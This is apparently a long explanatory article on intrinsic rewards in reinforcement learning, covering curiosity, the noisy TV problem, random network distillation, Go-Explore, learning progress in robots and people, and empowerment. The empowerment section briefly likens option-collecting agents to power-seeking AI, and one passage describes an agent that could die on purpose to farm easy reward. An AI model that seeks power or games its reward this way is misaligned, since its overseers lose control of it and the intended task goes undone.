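When scoring points and finding novelty required different behaviour, the agents pursued novelty. In ordinary Pong, their games grew longer while their scores levelled off, because they were maximising the number of bounces rather than winning points. When curiosity controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game emulator broke down and began cycling through random background colours. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. The study shows that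 an agent can learn to control a paddle or a running character from raw images with prediction error as its only reward, though whether that control is useful depends on the environment.

The researchers also combined curiosity with a reward for completing a task. They built a maze of nine rooms where agents received a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal in the furthest room. An agent with only this reward never found the goal. With curiosity added, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

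### The noisy TV problem

Prediction error stops being a good guide when some of it never goes away. In a room that always looks the same, by contrast, the error shrinks with each visit. A world model might at first give the room's view a probability of ½, and after n visits a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). The surprisal in bits is −log₂ of this probability. It is 1 bit on the first visit, about 0.14 on the tenth and about 0.014 on the hundredth, and it adds up to about 10 bits over a thousand visits.

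Suppose the next room has a screen that turns black or white at each step with equal probability. The best possible forecast gives each colour a probability of ½, so the agent receives a reward of 1 bit at every step. This reward never falls, even though the agent already knows everything about the screen. Squared error has the same flaw. If black is 0 and white is 1, the best forecast is 0.5, and the agent receives 0.25 at every step.

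This is the noisy TV problem. In a random environment, even an agent with a perfect world model receives an average surprisal equal to the entropy of what happens next, so it will seek out whatever is most random. Prediction errors can also persist in an environment that isn't random, if the world model is too simple or the agent cannot see everything relevant. The dark room in the previous section would trap a curious agent this way.

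Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their games, so they tested the thought experiment directly by adding a television to the nine-room maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. Agents with either random or inverse-dynamics features learned drastically more slowly, though some eventually learned to reach the goal consistently if trained for long enough. Inverse-dynamics features can filter out noise that has nothing to do with the agent, but here the agent's own action changed the channel. A change of channel is good evidence of which action the agent took, so training favors features that include it.

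One remedy, covered in the next section, is to reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for prediction error. Another is to keep rewarding error but have the agent predict something that contains no randomness.

### Random network distillation

Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried the second remedy. Their agent has two neural networks that take an image and produce a list of numbers. The target network has random parameters that never change. The predictor network has to learn to produce the same output as the target. At each step:

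1. The agent passes the current image through both networks.
2. It receives the squared difference between their outputs as intrinsic reward.
3. The predictor adjusts its parameters to bring its output for this image closer to the target's.

The predictor imitates the target's meaningless output well only on images similar to those it has trained on, so a large difference between their outputs indicates an unfamiliar image. The researchers checked this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit, and tested it on new pictures of that digit. Its error was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit.

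In principle, the predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every possible image, and the agent would then get no reward for novelty. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far.

The method removes two sources of lasting error. The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor has no randomness to learn. The predictor can also represent the same functions as the target, so it is not too simple to match it. The black-and-white screen soon stops giving the agent a reward, because the predictor learns the right output for both pictures, even though the order in which they appear is unpredictable.

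Random static is harder, because nearly every picture is new. Even a screen of 10 × 10 black or white squares can show 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, or about 10³⁰. Aubret and colleagues list random network distillation among the methods that do not solve this white-noise problem.

#### Two rewards, two value estimates

The agent also had to learn from the game's score, and Burda and colleagues argue that the two rewards need different treatment at the end of a game. If all future reward stops at "game over", a curious agent will be too cautious to try a dangerous jump to a secret room, because failing would mean giving up every later discovery. Its intrinsic return should therefore continue into the next game. The extrinsic return should stop, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this endlessly.

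A return is a sum of rewards, so the agent can estimate its two parts separately and add them:

V = V_extrinsic + V_intrinsic

The estimate of extrinsic return stops at the end of the game, while the intrinsic estimate continues into the next one. Each can also have its own discount factor, and the best agents used 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for novelty. A reward 500 steps ahead keeps about 61% of its value at 0.999 but less than 1% at 0.99, which matters in a game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. When both returns stopped at the end of the game, two estimates worked no better than one, so the benefit comes from treating the rewards differently rather than from estimating them separately.

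#### Montezuma's Revenge

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that had become the standard challenge for exploration. Each level has 24 rooms. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, avoid a creature, fetch a key and go back to open one of two doors. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) had given an agent a novelty bonus based on pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen a state from similar images. After 50 million frames of play, their agent had visited 15 rooms, while an agent without the bonus had visited two.

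In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained only on the random network distillation bonus, without the game's score, found 21 rooms. When the agent also received the score, it averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames. The same learning algorithm without the bonus reached 2,497, and the average human scores 4,753. One run visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, with 17,500 points.

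Burda and colleagues also trained an agent that kept the rest of the method but predicted the features of the next image, as in ordinary curiosity. It scored 400, and by the end of training it was stepping back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the player's previous action now and then, a common way to stop programs from memorising a sequence of moves. This meant the agent could not reliably predict which room it would see next at the boundary, so the boundary acted like a noisy TV.

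Once the successful agent had collected every reward it knew how to get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or slip between laser gates. Such moments are hard to reach and survive, so they made up little of its past experience and stayed novel. The agent also rarely solved the puzzle at the end of the first level. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The final room lies behind two doors, so the player has to give up the immediate points for opening two easier ones. The novelty bonus was too small to make the agent save its keys.

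### Did the bonuses help on other games?

These results came from different learning algorithms and amounts of training, which makes it hard to tell how much the bonus contributed. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained every agent for 200 million frames. Their main baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time.

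The bonuses clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge. The baseline scored 780, curiosity with inverse-dynamics features 2,796, pseudo-counts between 4,652 and 5,028 depending on the model used to produce the counts, and random network distillation 5,199. Random network distillation, the newer bonus, was hardly better than pseudo-counts.

The table shows these results alongside those of Burda and colleagues for six hard-to-explore games. Burda and colleagues used the learning algorithm PPO, and RND stands for random network distillation. The PPO agents trained for about ten times as long, so the fair comparison is between the two columns for the same algorithm.

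| Game | PPO, no bonus | PPO with RND | Rainbow, no bonus | Rainbow with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 780 | 5,199 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 26,039 | 19,422 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 1,999 | 1,246 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 1,793 | 1,684 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | −5 | −2 | 6,464 |

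In Venture, PPO scored nothing without the novelty bonus, but Rainbow scored 1,592 without it and did no better with it. Private Eye shows the same pattern more strongly. Researchers had classed these games as hard to explore because an early learning program failed at them with random exploration, but a stronger program did not.

The bonuses raised scores on some of the study's 60 Atari games and lowered them on others by about as much. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspected that this happened because bonuses are usually tuned on Montezuma's Revenge, so they retuned two of them on five other games. Scores rose on those five but not on easy games outside the set. Extending training to a billion frames didn't help on the hard games, except with random network distillation on Montezuma's Revenge. The only method that improved results across the whole collection adds noise to the agent's parameters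 and uses no bonus.

The comparison is not entirely fair to random network distillation. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used the bonus without the method's other techniques, which had been critical to its final performance. Rainbow may also already provide some of the bonus's benefit. It stores past experience and replays surprising events more often, so it can learn from a rare success without having to achieve another. Even so, the bonuses were presented as general exploration methods, and a large gain on one game out of 60 does little to support that claim.

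### Forgotten frontiers

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, proposed that novelty bonuses stall because of a problem they call detachment. An agent uses up intrinsic reward as it explores. Suppose it starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one, then wanders by chance into the eastern maze, finds plenty of novelty there and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers reward, but the route there is familiar and no longer does. The agent's neural network may also have forgotten the route while learning the eastern maze.

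Their second problem, derailment, arises when the agent does try to return. Exploring agents take some random actions throughout, even on routes they already know. If a promising room is 300 exact moves away and each move has a 1% chance of being a random mistake that ruins the attempt, the agent reaches the room only about once in 20 attempts.

Go-Explore, their alternative, keeps a list of the places it has reached. To make the list manageable, it shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 × 8 pixels and treats screens that look the same at this size as one place. It then repeats four steps:

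1. Choose a place from the list, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited.
2. Return there without exploring on the way, usually by restoring a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the list, along with the actions that led to them.

This is close to how the second agent got through the row of 20 locked doors in the first section. Novelty now determines where the search resumes instead of serving as a reward. In a second phase, a neural network learns from the best sequences of actions, with random disturbances added so that it can't memorise them.

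The method averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with around 11,500 for the best earlier agents with intrinsic rewards. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) tested a later version on eleven games that were hard to explore or on which programs still played worse than people. It beat the average human on all eleven. On Pitfall!, where earlier programs had scored nothing under the same rules, it reached 6,954 points, against 6,463 for the average human. Another group passed human level on all the Atari games at about the same time, but used mostly deterministic versions of the games, which Ecoffet and colleagues consider easier.

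A robotics experiment compared Go-Explore more directly with an intrinsic reward. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and was rewarded only for success. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, including two behind latched doors. An agent with a counting bonus, which divided the world into the same places as Go-Explore did, never succeeded in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. It earned intrinsic reward for touching the object but did not learn to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute mainly to derailment.

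Go-Explore had a considerable advantage here because it could restore the simulator to any saved state, while the other agent had to repeat every movement to get back. Nobody can restore a physical robot and its surroundings this way, so Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that trains a policy to travel back to a chosen place instead of restoring a saved state.

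## A robot that follows its own learning progress

An agent can also avoid the noisy TV problem by keeping its ordinary world model but earning reward only while the model's errors are falling. Random static brings no reward because the errors never shrink, and a blank wall brings none because there is no error left to remove. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reward, called learning progress, in 1991. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, used it as the reward for a robot dog on a baby's play mat. The dog learned to bite one toy and hit another without being rewarded for either.

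### Three activities and their error curves

Suppose a robot can look at a bare wall, push a ball or watch someone roll dice. It predicts what it will observe each time, and works out its average error over each round of ten attempts at an activity. With practice, the errors might develop like this:

| Round of practice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall (already mastered) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
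| Ball (learnable) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Dice (random) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Progress with the ball | – | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A robot that always chooses the activity with the largest error starts with the ball. After two rounds, its error with the ball is 0.40, less than the 0.50 for the dice, so it switches permanently to the dice. A robot that follows learning progress tries each activity for two rounds and finds that it makes progress only with the ball. It keeps pushing the ball until there is almost nothing left to learn.

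The robot can also practice a harder activity, balancing a stick, where its error starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.03 in each round of practice. At first the ball brings more progress, so the robot practices with the ball, though nobody has told it that this is the easier activity. After the sixth round, progress with the ball is down to 0.02, less than with the stick, so the robot switches to the stick.

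### Comparing like with like

The example assumes that the robot knows which attempts belong to which activity. Without that knowledge, it could only compare its latest errors with the ones just before, even if they came from different activities. If it turned from the dice to the wall, its error would drop from 0.50 to 0.02, and it would earn a reward of 0.48 without learning anything. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that such a robot would keep switching between activities instead of practising one.

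A robot in a new environment has no list of activities, only a stream of sensor readings and motor commands. The researchers' program, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, therefore sorts experience into kinds as it goes along:

1. The robot stores each experience: what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region contains more than a set number of experiences, the program splits it in two. It picks one sensor or motor value and a cut-off, such as "head turned further left than 0.3", so that the results within each half are as similar as possible.
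3. Each region has its own predictor, trained only on experiences from that region. In these experiments, the predictor looked up the most similar stored experience and predicted the same result.
4. Whenever the robot acts, the program adds the squared prediction error to the list for the region concerned.
5. To choose its next action, the robot draws up a list of candidates, finds the region each one falls in, and picks the one whose region has shown the most progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead, which keeps the information about neglected regions from going completely out of date.

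The reward for an action is the recent fall in the region's smoothed error:

progress = (average error 15 attempts ago) − (average error now)

Each average covers roughly the last 25 attempts in that region, so a single lucky prediction has little effect. If the average falls from 0.30 to 0.22, the robot's reward is 0.08. If the average rises, the reward is negative.

The researchers first tested the program on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that responded to sounds. One range of pitches made the toy jump to the robot, another made it stop, and a third made it move at random. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy. This was easy when the toy jumped to the robot and impossible when the toy moved at random. It was harder when the toy stood still than when it jumped, because the distance depended on the speed of both wheels.

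For the first 250 steps, the robot made all kinds of sounds. It then concentrated on the pitches that made the toy jump, and later on those that stopped it. In both phases it rarely chose pitches that had random effects. After about 3,000 actions, it was spending 85% of its time on the harder of the two learnable problems.

The researchers compared the progress-driven robot with one that acted at random and one that sought out the largest expected errors. The random robot was ahead at first, because a third of its actions involved the harder problem while the progress-driven robot was still working on the easy one. But over 100 repetitions, the progress-driven robot learned the harder problem about 2.6 times as fast as the random one. The error-seeking robot spent its time in uninteresting situations.

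### The Playground Experiment

For the main experiment, the researchers put a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, on a play mat with toys. One toy was suitable for biting and another for hitting. The dog could not walk, but it could make three movements, which it controlled with five numbers:

- It could turn its head, with one number for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical.
- It could bite after crouching in the direction it was looking, with one number for the depth of the crouch.
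- It could bash with a front leg, with one number for the strength and one for the angle.

The dog had three sensors, which detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of its head. It had to predict their readings after each action. At first it did not know that a bite worked only in the direction of a toy, or that it could detect a swinging toy only when facing it. Most random actions therefore had no effect it could sense.

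In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the dog's behaviour went through these phases:

1. It tried all its movements about equally often and rarely touched a toy.
2. It stopped biting and bashing and only moved its head.
3. It bit in all directions, mostly at nothing.
4. It bashed in all directions without looking at the toy it could hit.
5. It went back to looking, now around one toy, and learned where that toy appeared in its view and disappeared again.
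6. It bit the toy it could bite, often successfully, and returned to this a little later.
7. It looked at the other toy and hit it, often successfully.

The result of one run could have been due to chance, and each run took most of a day. So the researchers recorded several thousand of the dog's actions and their results, trained a simulation on them, and ran the program in it 200 times. They counted a phase whenever the dog concentrated on one type of behaviour for long enough.

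| What happened | Share of 200 simulated runs |
|---|---|
| Bit in all directions before biting the right toy | 93% |
| Bashed in all directions before hitting the right toy | 57% |
| Did both in that order | 53% |
| Did both in that order, after a phase of just looking | 34% |
| Concentrated on biting before bashing | 92% |
| Had a phase of regularly biting the toy | 100% |
| Had a phase of regularly hitting the toy | 78% |

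The order of biting and bashing is therefore reliable, but the complete sequence appeared in only about a third of the runs. Oudeyer and colleagues consider a third high, given how many sequences were possible, though they don't report how often the same sequence would appear under another reward. They compare the variation to differences among infants, most of whom sit before they crawl, while some crawl first.

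They explain the order by the number of values the dog has to control: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. If this is right, the sequence comes partly from the dog's body. The designers had also given the dog biting and bashing as ready-made movements, chosen sensors that detected exactly the effects of these movements, and put visual tags on the toys so the dog could recognise them. After each action, the dog waited until everything was still again, so no action changed the conditions for the next one. Learning progress selected the order in which the dog explored the possibilities its designers had given it.

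In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025), simulated robots also develop simple actions before the complex ones that depend on them. The robots learn to carry out instructions such as "push red cube" through curiosity-driven exploration.

### Goals that a robot sets itself

The robot dog chose actions without aiming at a particular result. It also considered only the reward for its next action, so it could not plan a series of unrewarding actions that led to something it could learn from. Oudeyer and colleagues leave planning for such delayed rewards to future work and regard the emergence of goals as one of the hardest open problems for this approach.

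An agent with goals can measure progress in its competence, or how often it achieves them. This differs from progress in prediction. A robot that misses the basket on every throw may already predict each miss perfectly, which leaves its predictions no room to improve even though its throwing could still improve a great deal.

Researchers including Sébastien Forestier, Cédric Colas and Oudeyer have developed agents of this kind. Colas and his colleagues call them autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Such an agent repeatedly picks a goal, tries to reach it, records whether it succeeded, and favours the types of goal on which its success rate is changing.

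Suppose a robot has attempted three types of goal 40 times each. It touched a toy in 19 of the first 20 attempts and 19 of the last 20. It pushed the toy into a box in 4 of the first 20 and 9 of the last 20. It never managed to move a picture painted on the wall. Its success rate rose by 25 percentage points for the box and not at all for the others, so it practises with the box. Once it can put the toy in the box reliably, it may succeed at goals it couldn't achieve before, such as closing the lid with the toy inside.

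This gives the robot more freedom than the dog had, but it still needs a set of possible goals and a way to tell whether it has reached one. If the designer describes goals as positions of the toy, the robot will never set itself the goal of making a sound with it.

### Surprisal, information gain and noise

Why falling errors are a better guide than large ones becomes clearer if we separate what an agent can learn from what it cannot. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, do this mathematically. Their agent doesn't know how its environment works, but it has a probability for each possibility θ. Its information gain from an observation s is the distance between its beliefs after the observation and its beliefs before:

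information gain = sum over θ of p(θ after s) · log₂ [ p(θ after s) / p(θ before s) ]

Suppose a button controls a faulty lamp that lights up either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent thinks both are equally likely. It presses the button and the lamp lights up. The probability that this is the 90% lamp rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the information gain is

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

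If the lamp stays dark, the gain is the same, because the agent becomes equally confident that it has the other lamp. Before the press, the agent gave light and dark a probability of ½ each, so its surprisal was 1 bit either way. The 0.47 bits of surprisal beyond the gain are noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which lamp it had.

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that this always holds on average, provided that the agent updates its beliefs correctly:

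expected surprisal = expected information gain + noise

The table compares the faulty lamp with two others. The reliable lamp always does the same thing, but the agent doesn't yet know whether it always lights up or never does. The random lamp lights up half the time, and the agent already knows this.

| First press | Surprisal | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
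| Faulty lamp | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Random lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An agent rewarded for surprisal has no reason to prefer any of the three lamps on the first press. After many presses, it still gets on average 1 bit per press from the random lamp, 0.47 from the faulty one and nothing from the reliable one, so it ends up ranking them in the wrong order, with the random lamp first.

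Information gain is the ideal reward for exploration here, but computing it is generally intractable because the agent must list every way its environment might work and keep a probability for each. Learning progress needs only predictions. It compares how probable the observation is under the updated world model with how probable it was before the update. For the faulty lamp, the probability of light rises from 0.5 to 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82 after the agent has seen it light up once, so learning progress is log₂(0.82/0.5), or about 0.71 bits. This overstates the information gain of 0.53 bits. For the reliable lamp both measures are 1 bit, and for the random lamp both are zero.

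### Reading progress from a model that learns in context

To measure learning progress this way, a program has to retrain its world model after each observation while its policy is also learning. Elmoznino and colleagues investigated whether in-context learning could avoid this retraining. A sequence model, the type of neural network behind language models, can train once on many environments of the same family. When it later receives the history of a new environment as input, it adapts its predictions to that history without changing its parameters. The researchers asked whether these predictions alone were enough to calculate a reward for learning.

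Suppose a robot pushes a ball off a table. To measure learning progress, we need to know how the model would now predict the result of the same push from the same position. But the model predicts what will follow from the current situation, and the ball is now on the floor. The model provides no way to apply what it has learned about the ball to an earlier moment.

The researchers also tried to measure progress by its effect on later predictions. They hid one observation from the model and calculated how much worse it predicted everything afterwards. This works with an ordinary sequence model, but it can count noise as progress. For example, a machine might drop a ball into one of eight boxes at random and leave it there for one more step. An agent that saw where the ball fell can predict its next position with certainty, while an agent that didn't has a one-in-eight chance of being right.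 The observation improves the next prediction by 3 bits, even if the agent already knew exactly how the machine works.

A better formula would not solve this. The researchers prove that for any reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions, there is an environment in which the average reward differs from the information gain. The proof covers environments where results are partly random and depend on the current state. They construct two environments where the average reward is the same, although the agent has more to learn in one of them.

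Both difficulties disappear when the effect of an action doesn't depend on the current state, as with the lamps. To measure learning progress, the program adds the observation to the model's input, repeats the same action, and reads off the probability of the same result. The measure based on later predictions also stops rewarding noise, because the result of one action helps predict the next only through what it shows about the environment. This measure then tends to understate the information gain, since it misses anything the agent learned that doesn't affect later observations. It becomes exact as the sequence gets longer. Many scientific experiments have this structure, and the play mat came close to it because the dog waited for everything to come to rest.

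Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three such environments:

- In a measuring task, the agent chose where to sample an unknown function on a square, some parts of which gave noisy readings. The agent trained on surprisal went to the noisy parts and learned less than one that sampled at random. Its test results got worse as its reward increased. Agents trained on either measure of progress did as well as one trained directly on the test score.
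- In Mastermind, the agent had to work out a secret colour code from the feedback on its guesses. Surprisal worked as well as the progress rewards in the ordinary game. The researchers then added a colour that the game replaced with a random one before it gave feedback. With this change, the surprisal agent did worse than random guessing, while the progress agents still did well.
- In Alchemy, the agent had to discover how potions transform stones. Surprisal again did well without noise and worse than random when one type of stone gave random results. The measure based on later predictions did best in the noisy version.

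These results confirm that noise causes the difference between the rewards, and that a pretrained sequence model can supply the predictions. However, the results depend on favourable conditions, because the models had trained on environments from the same family as the test and had already learned what kinds of rules occur in them. The researchers warn that a model trained on random actions may predict less well when a good explorer chooses the actions, and that large language models often assign poorly calibrated probabilities.

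### Do people follow their progress?

The idea came partly from observing children, so one would expect people to monitor their own progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let 382 people choose freely between four activities. In each activity, participants guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster from a particular family liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in a single feature, which determined the answer. In the next, a second feature varied but didn't matter. In the hardest learnable family, the answer depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the answer was random.

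After 15 compulsory guesses in each of the four families, participants made 250 more in families of their choice. The researchers promised everyone one dollar, regardless of performance. They told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. They told the other 186 only that they could choose as they liked.

| Share of free choices | Told to learn | Free to choose |
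|---|---|---|
| Easiest family | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Random family | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people who were told to learn learned more overall, and 88 of them mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 in the other group. But they spent more than a third of their time on the one family where there was nothing to learn, so the instruction evidently didn't keep them away from the human version of the noisy TV.

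To see what drove the choices, the researchers fitted a formula to each participant's decisions:

appeal of a family = w₁ · recent accuracy + w₂ · recent progress

Accuracy was the share of correct guesses in the last 15 attempts at that family, and progress was the change in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those attempts. The formula with both terms fit more than 70% of participants better than a formula with only one.

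Ten and colleagues compared participants whose choices depended mostly on progress with those who mostly chose families where their accuracy was low. Of the progress-driven participants, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of the others, who increasingly moved to the random family after about 80 choices. The theory predicts this pattern. But the researchers did not assign people to these strategies, so better learners may have had more progress to follow.

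The study gives weaker evidence that people in general prefer progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on progress was only 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in both. Many participants must therefore have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to leave a family when they were improving at it. The better fit shows that progress helps predict people's choices, but some people moved towards it and others away from it.

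Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a more consistent preference for learning progress. Their participants explored environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events, and were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making more progress. When they moved on, expected progress and novelty both affected which environment they chose next.

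### The cost of measuring progress

Real error curves are not as smooth as those in the first example, and progress is the difference between two noisy averages. Suppose a learner guesses at random between two foods. If we compare seven guesses with the next eight, the difference in the share of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points from chance alone. The learner will often seem to be improving or getting worse when it is still only guessing.

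Longer averages reduce the noise but make the measure slow. Suppose a learner's true accuracy rises by 3 percentage points from around 50%. It needs about 2,200 attempts before the improvement and another 2,200 after it to reduce the standard deviation of the measured change to half the size of the improvement. A learner with less time can't tell a difficult skill from an impossible one, so an agent that follows progress may give up on the problems that take longest to learn.

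Researchers also disagree about what to calculate. *The Curious U*, a 2025 review of theories of curiosity, notes that learning progress has no standard formula and that the name covers several different mechanisms. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a common version may be sub-optimal and that agents should use the size of any change in performance, whether a gain or a loss. This would send an agent back to a skill it is losing, but it would also make noise more attractive, because chance gains and losses no longer cancel out over time. With absolute values, the random guesser above would appear to make about 21 points of "progress" on average.

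Defenders of learning progress can reply that the ideal alternative is much harder to compute. *The Curious U* describes progress as an approximation to optimal learning that takes little computation, needing only a record of past performance and a subtraction. The simulated robot also shows that the method can be worth a slower start, since it overtook the random one.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much of the environment is unlearnable. In ordinary Mastermind, where feedback has no noise, surprisal guided the agent just as well as learning progress and was simpler to compute. Learning progress is more useful to a robot that operates for a long time among many things it can never predict, provided it learns quickly enough to detect its own progress.

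## Agents that keep their options open

Prediction error and learning progress both depend on how well an agent predicts its surroundings. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a reward that depends on how much the agent could change what it will observe. They called it empowerment and defined it as the maximum information an agent's actions can carry into its future observations. A person in an open field has more empowerment than a person in a locked cell. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), Salge, Glackin and Polani gave simulated agents no other aim, and the agents built staircases and bridges and sheltered from lava. An agent that collects options for itself resembles the power-seeking machines that AI safety researchers worry about, and several groups have trained assistants to empower people instead.

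### Information from actions to observations

Suppose an agent takes an action A and later makes an observation S. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the observation, which is the average surprisal for someone who doesn't know which action the agent took. H(S | A) is the average surprisal for someone who does know. The difference is the mutual information, which measures how much the action determines the observation. If a switch reliably turns a lamp on or off, and the agent uses both positions equally often, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp flickers at random whatever the agent does, the mutual information is zero.

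Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that never touches the switch has no influence on the lamp, although it could have. Empowerment therefore takes the largest value over all ways of choosing the actions, which engineers call the capacity of a channel:

empowerment = maximum over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(a₁, …, aₙ ; observation after n steps)

The number n sets how far ahead the agent looks. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that an influence counts only if the agent can observe it. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that the action probabilities in this formula are used only to measure what the agent could do, not to choose its actions. To act on the measure, the agent compares the states its next action could lead to and moves to the one with the most empowerment.

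### A grid with five actions

If chance plays no role, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. For example, an agent on a grid might be able to move in four directions or stay where it is, and observe only its position. A move into a wall leaves it in place.

| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
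|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

There are 25 sequences of two actions, but many end in the same cell, such as "up, right" and "right, up". The corner also shows why the definition takes a maximum. An agent there that picks among its five actions at random stays in place three times out of five, and the mutual information is 1.37 bits. The mutual information reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when the agent picks its actions so that it ends up in each of the three reachable cells equally often.

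Now suppose the floor is slippery. With some probability, a random one of the five actions replaces the one the agent chose. The one-step values fall as follows:

| Chance of a random action | Open floor | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 20% | 1.37 bits | 0.91 bits |
| 50% | 0.55 bits | 0.36 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The agent can still reach all five cells on the slippery open floor, but it has less control over which one it reaches. With a 20% chance of slipping, its empowerment there is lower than in a dry corner, where it is 1.58 bits. Losses of this size are easy to produce. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) generated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, compared with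 2.32 if the agent could reliably choose any outcome.

The noisy TV does not attract this agent, because a screen that changes at random carries no information about the agent's actions. But a television with eight channels and a working remote control provides 3 bits of that information at every step, even after the agent has seen every channel a thousand times.

### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

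Salge and colleagues tested empowerment in a simulated world of blocks modelled on the computer game Minecraft. The first world was 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high, with earth in the bottom five layers and the agent on top. At each turn, the agent could move in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. It could carry one block at a time.

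The agent's program worked out what the world would be like after each possible action. From each of those outcomes, it tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different positions the agent ended up in. The agent took the action with the highest count.

The researchers ran this program with three different bodies for 1,000 turns each:

- The standard agent could climb one block. It dug down and used the earth to build staircases, which gave it access to both the upper and lower levels.
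- An agent that couldn't climb usually stayed where it was. If it had dug a hole, it could not have got out again.
- A flying agent dug a shaft through the middle and destroyed the blocks, since they were only in its way.

The program was the same each time, so the differences came from the agents' bodies. The researchers also calculated how much empowerment each agent would have had in the others' worlds. The climber's finished world gave the other two less empowerment than it gave the climber, and the flyer's cleared space suited neither of the others.

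In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world in two. Any agent next to lava died, and its moves then had no effect. The researchers set no penalty for dying, but a dead agent can reach only one position, which gives it a value of log₂ 1 = 0. The agent usually picked up a block at a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. In a third world, lava spread across the surface. Some agents stood on a small island of earth, others dug tunnels and sealed the entrance, and a few stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials.

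A large penalty for touching lava would also have kept the agents alive, as Salge and colleagues acknowledge, but it would not have led them to build a bridge or extend a cave, whereas one reward produced all of this behaviour. The agents had considerable help, however, from an exact model of a world with no randomness and from the researchers' decision to count only the positions an agent could reach, so the reward amounted to a preference for mobility.

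### When there are too many futures to count

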